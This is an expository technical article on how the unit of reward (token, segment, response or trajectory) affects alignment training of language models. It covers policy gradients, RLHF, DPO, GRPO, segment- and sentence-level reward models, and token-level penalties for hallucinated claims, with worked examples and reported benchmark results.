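# How the unit of reward in alignment training affects a model's behaviour

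## Where a reward enters the training of a language model

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that can already predict text so that its answers become more helpful, honest and safe. They either give it good answers to imitate or score the answers it writes and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. A model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, but a single score usually covers many tokens. Developers therefore have to decide how much text each score should cover and which tokens should change because of it. These decisions affect whether training removes a false statement and whether the model still behaves safely when someone tampers with the start of an answer.

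Suppose a user asks which ocean is the smallest, and the model answers that it is the Arctic Ocean, which lies in the far north and covers about 12.5 million square kilometres. Only the area is wrong; it is closer to 14 million. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same answer to contrast two kinds of grading. A grader that scores the whole answer gives it −0.2, a mild penalty on everything in it. A grader that scores tokens can give −2 to one spot. Training could penalise the digits, the sentence that contains them, or the whole answer. Penalising only the digits seems best, but someone has to find the error first. Penalising the whole answer requires only one judgement, but it also penalises correct words such as "Arctic".

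### Four units, four choices

The stretch of output that receives one score is the unit of reward. Four sizes are in common use:

- A token. In the ocean answer, the number 12.5 takes up a few of them.
- A segment, meaning a run of tokens inside a response, such as a claim, a sentence or a reasoning step. The clause about the area is one.
- A response, which is everything the model writes in answer to one prompt.
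- A trajectory, the full record of an agent's task, with its reasoning, its actions and the results it observed. If the model had searched the web for the area, pasted it into a table and emailed the table to a colleague, all of that would be one trajectory.

A training team makes four separate choices about reward, and picking a unit does not settle all of them. People often conflate these choices by using words like "dense" or "token-level".

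Developers choose which stretch of text to score and, separately, which tokens receive the credit or blame. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked only the final answers to maths problems but gave each of six segments in a solution its own credit. They cut the solution at five points and had the model finish it several times from each cut. A segment's credit was the change in the share of correct endings between its start and its end. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also start with one score per response. They raise a token's credit when tokens with similar internal activations appear more often in correct answers to the same question than in wrong ones.

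Developers must also choose how far ahead to sum rewards. There is little to decide when a response gets one score at its end, because every token comes before that score. But an agent may collect rewards at many steps, and training can credit an action with only the next reward or with all later rewards until the task ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) likewise separates how far back reward information travels from how finely training divides the credit.

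The last choice is the context from which training starts, which is usually a prompt alone. The context for each token is the prompt plus everything written so far, so a team can also start from a partial answer, including one that already contains a false figure or the beginning of something harmful. Training directly adjusts predictions only in the contexts that occur during training, and safety training that starts from prompts alone tends to change mainly the first few tokens.

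### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning on language models is based on one formula, the policy gradient. The policy is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token.

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

On the left, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the model earns, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ for the direction of parameter change that raises this average fastest. On the right, $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, the tokens before it in the response are $y_{<t}$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave that token. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\cdot)$,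 called the push here, is the change in the parameters that would make the token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ is a signed number that multiplies the push, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and responses, in practice taken over a batch.

The reward enters training only through $A_t$. As Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a human verdict, a unit test or another model.

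Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, spell out an identity used below. At any point in a response, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. Making one token more likely makes the others less likely, and the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by those probabilities, average to zero. Because of this, training can subtract from the reward any baseline that does not depend on the token, and can ignore rewards that arrived before it, without changing the expected gradient. Both steps reduce noise in the gradient estimates. The advantage is therefore usually the reward still to come minus the average reward expected from that point.

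### Where four methods put the reward

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward in the ordinary sense. The model learns to imitate demonstrations by reducing the loss $-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $y$ is now the demonstrator's text. This amounts to using the formula above with an advantage of +1 at every token, except that the text comes from a person or another model. No token gets a negative advantage, so if a demonstration wrongly gives the Arctic's area as 12.5 million square kilometres, training raises the probability of that mistake along with that of the facts around it.

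Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with people comparing pairs of responses. Engineers fit a reward model $R$ to the comparisons, so that the probability of people preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model then scores each new response once, at its last token. Every token also carries a small penalty for departing from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

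$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{if }t<T\end{cases}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over samples is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. Xu and colleagues write the result as a list of per-token rewards in which every entry except the last contains only the KL term.

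Tokens before the last one can also receive credit or blame. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from any partial response. Suppose the critic's prediction for the ocean answer stays at 0.8 until the model writes "12.5" and then falls to 0.3. Ignoring the KL term, the one-step advantage at that point is −0.5, even though the reward model has not yet scored the response. With a perfect critic, the blame falls on the right tokens. Shen and colleagues note that real critics roughly double the memory and compute required and become unreliable when rewards are sparse or binary, as they often are for language models.

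DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with both the reward model and the critic. It takes a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training therefore pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, scaling all these pushes by a single number that depends on how well the model already separates the two responses. If the responses open with identical words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly. After the first difference, the pushes on a word that appears in both responses no longer cancel exactly, because its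 context differs.

GRPO drops the critic and keeps the sampling. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, or rollouts, and a checker or reward model scores each one. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

and every token in the rollout gets that same number. With eight answers to the ocean question, four of them giving the right area, each token in the four good answers gets +1 and each token in the four bad ones gets −1, "Arctic" included. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term and leaves it out of the reward.

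### Why a copied score is noisy rather than wrong

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO with a reward only at the end gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. They call this a credit assignment failure, because filler in a successful answer gets as much credit as the step that made it succeed. This is accurate for a single answer, but the combined effect of many answers during training is different.

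Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the policy gradient as a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. When the policy trains on its own samples, their token-by-token version comes to

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\text{Cov}\big(Q_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big|\,x,y_{<t}\big)\right],$$

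where $Q_t$ is the average final reward given the token at position $t$ and everything before it. If all the tokens the model might write at some point lead to the same average reward, $Q_t$ does not vary there, the covariance is zero, and so is the expected update. Each single answer still delivers a full-sized push at that position. The pushes point up after good answers and down after bad ones, and over enough answers they cancel. Where the choice does matter, as with the area, they accumulate. Copying one score to every token therefore gives the right update on average, by the standard of whatever reward the developers chose.

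A 100-token version of the ocean answer shows how slow the cancelling is. At one position, the model writes the area and is equally likely to get it right or wrong. At each of the other 99, it picks evenly between two harmless wordings, such as "covers" and "spans". The checker gives 1 for the right area and 0 otherwise. The average reward is ½, so the advantage is +½ or −½, copied to all 100 tokens. With two equally likely options, the push on the log-odds of one option is +½ if the model picked it and −½ if it picked the other.

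The update towards the right area is the product of the two numbers, which is ½ × ½ = ¼ when the area is right and (−½) × (−½) = ¼ when it is wrong. Every answer therefore moves the area's position in the correct direction. At each harmless position, the product is +¼ or −¼ with equal chance. The table shows the effect of averaging over more answers.

| Answers averaged | Update at the area token | Typical stray update at each other token | Share of the update's squared size that is useful |
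|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 99% |

Putting the credit on the area token alone would remove the stray updates. *BoostAPR* (2026), a paper on automated program repair, gives a milder example in which 20 tokens of a 100-token patch are real edits, so ideal credit cuts the variance fivefold. *OPPO* (2026) defines ideal credit as the change in expected reward when the model adds a token.

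Most stray updates are smaller than in the toy case, because models are close to certain about most tokens. When a model picks a wording to which it gave a 99% probability, the push is 0.01 rather than ½. But stray updates can also do more harm than the toy case suggests, because all positions share the same parameters and an update at one can disturb predictions at others.

### What weakens the averaging

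The averaging argument depends on having many samples from a fixed model, but in training each batch is small and the model changes after it. Stray updates therefore become part of the model that generates the next batch. Samples must also differ in correctness. If the model gets the area right one time in ten, all eight answers in a group are wrong 43% of the time. GRPO then computes an advantage of zero for every rollout, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model never gets the area right, averaging over more samples will not teach it to.

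Comparing each rollout with a group mean that includes the rollout itself introduces only a mild error. Han and Hu show that, without division by the standard deviation, it only scales the expected update, by seven-eighths for a group of eight, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for this. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that the estimated advantage is biased when one counts only groups with mixed outcomes, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. For a single prompt, this bias still only changes the scale of the update, because the uncounted groups contribute nothing to it. The scale differs across prompts, however, so some prompts gain weight at the expense of others.

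Dividing by the standard deviation also shifts weight between prompts, in favour of those with lopsided results. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, while in an even split every answer gets plus or minus 1. The sizes of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 in the lopsided group and 8 in the even split. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, a wider relative gap. Since the even split has the larger total even with the division, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training practice, goes a little far in concluding that nearly decided prompts dominate the update. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division doesn't change the expected direction of the update for each prompt.

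Dividing by length is a more serious problem. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100. Padding a wrong answer therefore reduces the penalty on each token. Here a copied score is wrong on average, because it systematically favours tokens that do nothing for correctness. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, was trained with GRPO. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since hard questions also draw long answers. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Liu and colleagues identified both the length problem and the weighting of prompts. Their variant,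 Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

Clipping is another source of bias. To save computation, PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch, and by the second step the model in training differs from the model that wrote the answers. A ratio of the two models' probabilities corrects for this, and clipping limits the ratio's influence so that no token's probability moves too far. Han and Hu show that with clipped ratios, the pushes at a given position no longer average to zero, so a score copied to every token can leave a net push on tokens that made no difference to the reward. Subtracting the mean push at each position removes this bias. The problem does not arise when training takes one step on fresh samples from the same model.

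The argument does not apply to DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The cancelling depends on the current model sampling its own tokens, so that harmless wording appears in both good and bad answers. In a fixed dataset, a phrase may appear more often in rejected responses, perhaps because the model that wrote them used it often. DPO then makes the phrase less likely, and further passes over the same pairs repeat the effect.

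### The price of finer credit

If copied scores are merely noisy, a team can reduce the noise by drawing more samples. Singh and colleagues tested whether better credit takes less compute than this, using maths problems and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They took one step per fresh batch, without clipping. Their method cuts a solution at several points and generates several endings from each cut. With four endings per cut, its updates were 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO's, and it led by 1.5 percentage points after equal numbers of updates. But the extra endings made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates against 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

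They also tried a critic that reads the model's internal activations, which takes little compute and needs no extra endings. Its two forms came within two points of plain GRPO at equal tokens and fell slightly behind at equal training time. Zhao and colleagues report better results with activations, with gains of up to 6.63% in their average score across maths benchmarks. Given Singh and colleagues' result, one would want to see that comparison made at equal compute before relying on it.

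Short maths answers with an automatic checker are close to the best case for copied scores, because generating another sample takes very little compute. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) estimates that an agent's trajectory can run to between a hundred thousand and a million tokens. At that length, each extra sample takes a lot of compute and contains far more irrelevant tokens.

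## Choosing the unit a preference reward model scores

Preference data usually records which of two whole responses a person liked better. If one answer names the right ocean but gives the wrong area, and another gives the right area but rambles, the rater's choice doesn't show which part decided it. Xu and colleagues add that raters find such pairs hard to compare because each answer is good in some places and bad in others. Scoring parts of a response separately would still help training, since copying one score to every token makes the updates noisy.

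Scoring whole responses is still common. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf reward model to score the policy's answers and applies a penalty that grows linearly with length. Teams that want finer scores can pay people to mark parts of answers. They can also edit bad answers, divide a response's score among its tokens, or train a reward model that scores parts but learns from comparisons of whole responses.

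### Labelling and editing the parts

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues used human labels on short stretches of text to reward each stretch separately. Li, Li and colleagues call this kind of labelling labour-intensive in *RED* (2024), and much of the later work tries to avoid it.

Labels on parts of a response can also provide less information than expected. It is hard to rate a sentence such as "I hope this email finds you well" by itself. In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) labelled each sentence in HelpSteer, a set of rated assistant answers, on five scales, including correctness and verbosity. Most of the scores in the examples they print are 4. On general tasks, a reward model trained on the sentence labels was less accurate than one trained on whole responses.

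Xu and colleagues find the parts by editing. They took the less preferred response from each pair in a standard dataset and had a language model, Claude 2, improve it with light, targeted changes. In the ocean answer, an edit might replace 12.5 with 14. The original and the edited version then form a new preference pair. The reward model scores every token, and a response's score is the average over its $T$ tokens. If both versions have the same length and the words they share get the same scores, the shared words cancel and the loss becomes

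$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U}r_t^{\text{edited}}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U}r_t^{\text{original}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the set of positions that the edit changed and $r_t$ is the score of the token at position $t$. All the training pressure falls on the edited tokens. The cancellation is only approximate, because words after an edit have a new context and the reward model may score them differently.

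The experiment used LLaMA-7B, with Claude judging its answers against those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. PPO with ordinary preference pairs won 46.5% of comparisons. Edited pairs with one score per response raised this to 51.2%, and token scores raised it to 51.6%, each with an error of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the edited pairs, and the 0.4 points from token scores could easily be chance. Since Claude models did both the editing and the judging, some of the gain may reflect Claude's preferences. Token scores did halve the time PPO took to reach its best performance, from four hours to two.

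### Dividing one score among the tokens

RED needs no new labels and no new reward model. An ordinary reward model can produce a score after any token, although its training only taught it to score complete responses. Li, Li and colleagues give each token the change in that score:

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{<t}).$$

As with a critic's predictions in PPO, a drop in the score at the wrong digits puts the blame on them. Adding up the rewards from position $t$ to the end makes all the scores in between cancel:

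$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\tilde r_k=R(x,y)-R(x,y_{<t}).$$

The subtracted term depends only on the text before token $t$, so it is a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. As long as training credits each token with all later rewards, RED has the same objective as a single final score. The reward model in effect also serves as a critic, which makes updates less noisy if its score for an unfinished answer predicts the final score well.

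Li, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, about as large as the rewards' spread, and corrected the total at the last token. Training still went better than with a single final score. The same algebra explains this result. The noise cancels in the sum above as the intermediate scores do, leaving only noise from before token $t$, which again acts as a baseline.

On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, RED did much better than plain PPO with LLaMA-7B. GPT-4 preferred the RED-trained model's answers to those of the supervised starting model in 59.5% of cases, against 33.5% for plain PPO. The benefit is less clear with newer models. RED raised wins by 6.5 points and losses by 6 points with LLaMA3-8B, and raised wins by 5 points and losses by 6.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B. How the score is divided also matters. An earlier technique, attention-based credit (ABC), splits the score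 according to the reward model's attention weights. With LLaMA-7B, it ended with a lower average reward than plain PPO.

### A reward model for segments

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), Yin, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model to score short phrases. They argue that a token is often too small to mean anything. For example, one tokenizer's vocabulary includes "Brit", "cod" and "redd". The value of such a fragment depends on the text that follows, which the reward model does not yet have when it scores the fragment.

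Their first step is to cut the text. They run each response through the supervised model from which training starts and measure the entropy of its prediction at each position,

$$H_i=-\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v),$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. Entropy is low when the model is nearly sure of the next token. A new segment starts wherever entropy exceeds 1.75, which with natural logarithms is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens. After "Arctic", the word "Ocean" is easy to predict, so the two would share a segment. The digits of the area are harder to predict and would probably start a new one.

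The reward model gives each segment a score $r_k$, taking the text before it into account. A response with $K$ segments gets the average,

$$e(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k,$$

and training minimises $-\log\sigma(e(x,y_w)-e(x,y_l))$ over ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The labels constrain only these averages. Many ways of dividing an average among segments fit a single comparison equally well, so the model has to learn what a segment is worth from patterns across many pairs. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, and they warn that another dataset may need a different rule.

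The next step prepares the scores for PPO, which adds up the segment scores where the fitting averaged them. The zero point now matters: if a typical segment scores above zero, an answer can earn more simply by having more segments. Typical scores also change from the start of a response to its end. For a segment at relative position $p=k/K$, Yin and colleagues therefore estimate the usual mean and standard deviation with two simple regressions,

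$$\text{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \text{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma,$$

and replace $r_k$ with $(r_k-\text{Mean}(p))/\text{Std}(p)$. The four coefficients come from a set of already scored responses.

Finally, they split each segment's score evenly among its tokens. In a four-token segment with a score of 0.8, each token gets 0.2. Copying the full 0.8 to each token would raise the segment's total to 3.2 and give long segments more influence.

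The table compares policies that Yin and colleagues trained with PPO on different units. Each cell gives two win rates in per cent, both judged by GPT-4o. The first is for the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, and the second is for the 500 difficult queries in Arena-Hard. The two Phi models each have 3.8 billion parameters, and they tried sentences as the unit only on the first.

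| Unit scored | Phi3-mini Instruct | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 / 25.1 | 14.9 / 14.5 | 16.3 / 10.4 |
| Response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 / 32.8 | – | – |
| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |

Segments come first in every column, but some of the margins are small. With 805 prompts, chance alone moves a 25% win rate by about 1.5 points, more than segments' lead over tokens on AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored out of ten, that model scored 7.15 with segments, 7.13 with tokens and 7.11 with responses.

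The gain seems to come from how the policy receives the scores. When Yin and colleagues collapsed the segment model's output into one score per response, Phi3-mini reached 27.2% on AlpacaEval, about the same as with an ordinary response-level model. When they instead used a response-level model to score segments, the policy fell to 14.4%, below its starting score, and its answers shrank to less than half their starting length.

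The details of the procedure matter as much as the unit. Without normalisation, the segment method reached only 19.6% on AlpacaEval. Normalising with one global mean and standard deviation gave 17.3%, less than an ordinary response-level reward. Copying the full segment score to each token gave 26.3%. Leaving the score undivided gave 26.0% and longer answers, but also the best Arena-Hard result, 39.1%. A team that used segments without these adjustments could easily end up with a worse model than before.

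### A reward model for sentences

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), Qiu, Li and colleagues score each sentence. A reward model processes text from left to right, so its output at the end of a sentence reflects everything up to that point. To get the sentence's own score, they subtract the output at the end of the previous sentence. RED does the same for tokens, but here the subtraction is part of the reward model's training.

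Qiu and colleagues multiply each difference by a learned weight before adding them up. The weight is larger when the model's internal summary of the text so far resembles its summary of the full response. Without the weights, the intermediate outputs would cancel, leaving the output for the whole response minus the output for the prompt. The prompt's output is the same for both responses in a pair, so the result would be an ordinary response-level model.

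The sentence-level reward model averaged 2.7 percentage points higher accuracy than a response-level model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The effect on a trained policy is less clear. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, a Llama3.2-3B policy trained with sentence rewards beat one trained with response rewards in 58.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Correcting for length lowered that figure to 51.4%, close to a tie, but raised the figure against token rewards from 53.4% to 62.8%.

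Scoring sentences was not enough by itself here either. Qiu and colleagues trained a sentence-level version without the subtraction and the learned weights. Against the full method, it won 40.1% of comparisons, while a response-level model won 44.0%.

They also took sentence scores from an ordinary response-level model by subtraction, much as RED does, but the full method beat this version in 76.5% of comparisons. They attribute the result to the model's errors on unfinished text. This explanation is hard to reconcile with RED's gains, since by the algebra above these errors should add noise rather than change the goal. The noise may have been large enough to spoil this run, so a team would benefit from checking how its own reward model scores partial answers before relying on those scores.

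### Parts that disagree with the whole

RED and the segment and sentence models can penalise a false sentence in a preferred response, or reward the true parts of a rejected one. Two other methods can only update a part in the direction set by the whole response, which limits what they can correct.

Li, Xiong and colleagues start from token scores and cut the text wherever the score jumps. They then compare each segment's score with a baseline and train only on the segments that agree with the preference label for the whole response. A margin around the baseline keeps small fluctuations from producing many tiny segments. In a rejected ocean answer, this would penalise the wrong area but not "Arctic", as intended. In a preferred answer, training would skip the wrong area, so it would no longer reinforce the error but would not penalise it either.

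They applied the mask to PPO, DPO and rejection sampling, which trains on the best of several sampled answers. With Qwen2-7B, the mask typically raised the win rate against the starting model by about 10 points. Across 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, average accuracy was higher with the mask than without it, by 0.8 points for DPO, 1.2 for PPO and 1.9 for rejection sampling. Much of this gain came from avoiding damage, since ordinary PPO and rejection sampling slightly lowered the model's average accuracy.

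Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, a method published in July 2026, divide credit in two stages. They delete single words from a sentence, up to three in turn, and record how the reward model's score for the whole response changes. From these changes they estimate each sentence's influence, and a formula borrowed from bargaining theory turns the estimates into shares of the credit. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The advantage of token $t$ is

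$$A_t=A^{\text{response}}\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right],$$

where $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, $\lambda$ sets how far the shares count, and clipping limits extreme values. Shares are never negative, so every token keeps the sign of the response's advantage. If the ocean answer as a whole scores above the baseline, training reinforces the wrong area along with everything else. It may even reinforce it more than the surrounding words, since Chen and colleagues want numbers and names to carry extra weight.

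The main aim was stable training. With Gemma-2-9B, the average step-to-step change in the PPO objective over the first 1,000 steps was 0.0010, against 0.0113 for ordinary RLHF. The spread around each average was larger than the average itself. Late in training the averages were closer, at 0.0072 and 0.0111, and the policy had moved further from its reference model than under ordinary RLHF.

A separate reward model scored the new method's answers higher than those of ordinary RLHF in 51.1% of cases and lower in 39.5%. Against SCAR, a token-level method that estimates each part's average contribution to the score, the new method's lead was smaller, at 45.8% to 44.1%. The new method's training steps each took 81.5% longer than those of ordinary RLHF. The methods were compared after the same number of steps, so ordinary RLHF might have caught up if given the same computing time.

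### How each unit fails

Li, Xiong and colleagues write the choice of unit as a trade-off between two errors:

$$\text{error}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in S_k}(r_t-r_k)^2+c^2K.$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of tokens in segment $k$, $r_t$ is the true value of token $t$, $r_k$ is the score its segment gets, and $c^2$ is the noise in each score. With one score for the whole response, the noise term is small, but "Arctic" and the wrong digits get the same score. With one score per token, the first term vanishes and the noise grows with length. The formula somewhat overstates the error of large units because it treats a copied score as a lasting error, although on-policy training averages much of it out.

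Token scores can be very noisy. Li, Xiong and colleagues report that token scores vary ten to a hundred times as much as response scores. In examples from Yin and colleagues, a token-level model gave high scores to some letters of "Truths" and "meditation" but not to the rest of each word. The same model also gave high scores to tokens in the second repeat of a repetitive answer about earthquakes, while their segment-level model scored the repeats consistently low. These are selected examples, but problems also appeared in training. Chen and colleagues report that in one run with a high learning rate, the rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while their own method remained stable.

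A response score avoids this kind of noise but arrives only once, after the last token. Chen and colleagues also argue that it ties the size of an update to length, because a longer response contributes more tokens that all push in the same direction. They note that this does not by itself make answers longer. But reward models often favour longer answers, and scoring smaller units does not solve this. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Phi3-mini's AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,473 characters before training. The average rose to 1,940 with token scores, 2,257 with segment scores, 2,626 with sentence scores and 2,164 with response scores.

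A segment's score depends on where the text is cut. Qiu and colleagues point out that a full stop can also be a decimal point, so a simple punctuation rule could split "12.5" even when that number is the error training should correct. They use a trained segmentation model instead, and the smallest version they tried led to the worst policy. Li, Xiong and colleagues give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", where a cut at the comma turns a true sentence into a false segment followed by a correction. When Yin and colleagues cut text by entropy, segments of about three to seven words gave better results than shorter ones.

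### Evidence on harmful output

Most of these comparisons measure general answer quality rather than safety, including Yin and colleagues' three benchmarks, Xu and colleagues' win rates and Qiu and colleagues' AlpacaEval results. RewardBench has a safety category, but it tests how a reward model ranks finished answers, not what a trained policy writes. Li, Xiong and colleagues call their win-rate test adversarial, but it consists of 1,000 samples from HelpSteer and a set of maths solutions, with no attempts to break the model's safeguards. None of the experiments measured resistance to prefix attacks.

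Li, Li and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, applied RED to both, and measured harm by counting how many answers the harm model rated safe. In four comparisons with PPO, the safe share rose by between 0.1 and 7.1 percentage points. With RLOO, a method that compares rollouts and needs no critic, it fell from 44.2% to 37.0% while the helpfulness score rose. Finer credit appears to have made training more effective at increasing the combined reward, including where that meant giving up safety for helpfulness.

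Chen and colleagues tested their policies on harmful requests and on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. For AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, they used a reward model to compare pairs of answers. Their method beat ordinary RLHF by 52.5% to 43.4% but lost to SCAR by 49.6% to 44.4%. An answer can win even when both answers comply with the harmful request, so these results do not show how often any of the policies refused.

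## Penalising false claims without punishing true ones

Factual claims that the evidence does not support are the easiest faults to locate. A checker can compare each claim in an answer with a document and mark the wrong words, such as the 12.5 in the ocean answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, measured how much of an answer such faults take up. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, answer each financial question eight times from supplied documents. On average, 2.77% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, meaning the documents did not support them. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucination.

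This combination is a problem for training that gives each answer a single pass or fail, because an answer with one wrong percentage fails just as one that is mostly invented does. GRPO also gets no training signal from groups in which all eight answers contain a mistake.

### How BALTO assigns credit

BALTO (balanced token-level policy optimization) starts with a second language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which lists the checkable claims in an answer and compares each with the reference document. For every claim that the document contradicts or does not support, this evaluator copies out the smallest wrong span. If an answer says that revenue fell by 11.4% in 2024 and only the percentage is wrong, the span is "11.4%". If the evaluator cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as false. A program then maps the spans onto tokens and sets the advantages:

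$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if token }t\text{ is false}\\N^-/N^+&\text{if token }t\text{ belongs to a supported claim}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $N^-$ is the number of false tokens in the answer and $N^+$ is the number of supported factual tokens. The remaining tokens, including filler and the correct words inside a false claim, are neutral. If an answer has no false tokens, every advantage is zero.

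The table compares how BALTO and GRPO treat a 200-token answer in which 5 tokens are false, 50 are supported and 145 are neutral. For GRPO, it assumes a group in which half of the answers pass and this one fails.

| Tokens | Number | BALTO, each | BALTO, total | Response-wide, each | Response-wide, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 5 | −1 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Supported | 50 | +0.1 | +5 | −1 | −50 |
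| Neutral | 145 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −145 |

The response-wide penalty puts ten times as much weight on the true claims as on the false one. Standard GRPO also divides by all 200 tokens, while BALTO divides by the 55 factual ones, so BALTO pushes a false token 3.6 times as hard. GRPO's pushes on the true claims cancel over enough samples, as they do whenever one score is copied across a response. BALTO's benefits are therefore that it reduces noise and that it provides a usable signal when every answer in a group fails.

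A drawback of BALTO is that a token's advantage depends on its own label and the two counts, not on what the token leads to. If the model begins a sentence that requires a figure it can't reliably supply, BALTO penalises the false figure but not the opening words, which a response-wide penalty would also penalise.

The positive advantages add up to $N^-$, so they balance the negative ones. This ties the credit for true claims to the number of errors, so adding true claims to a correct answer brings no extra credit. Oddly, it also gives true tokens more credit in worse answers. With 25 false tokens instead of 5, each of the 50 supported tokens would get +0.5.

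### The variance theorem

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's under certain conditions. Write the raw update from one answer as $\sum_t w_tg_t$, where $g_t$ is the push for token $t$ and $w_t$ its advantage. They fix the length $T$, the reward and the token labels, and assume that every token's push then has the same covariance matrix. The pushes at positions $i$ and $j$ may have any correlation $\rho_{ij}$, provided that the average over all pairs is not negative. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one push, the variance of the update is

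$$\sigma^2\left(\sum_t w_t^2+\sum_{i\neq j}w_iw_j\rho_{ij}\right).$$

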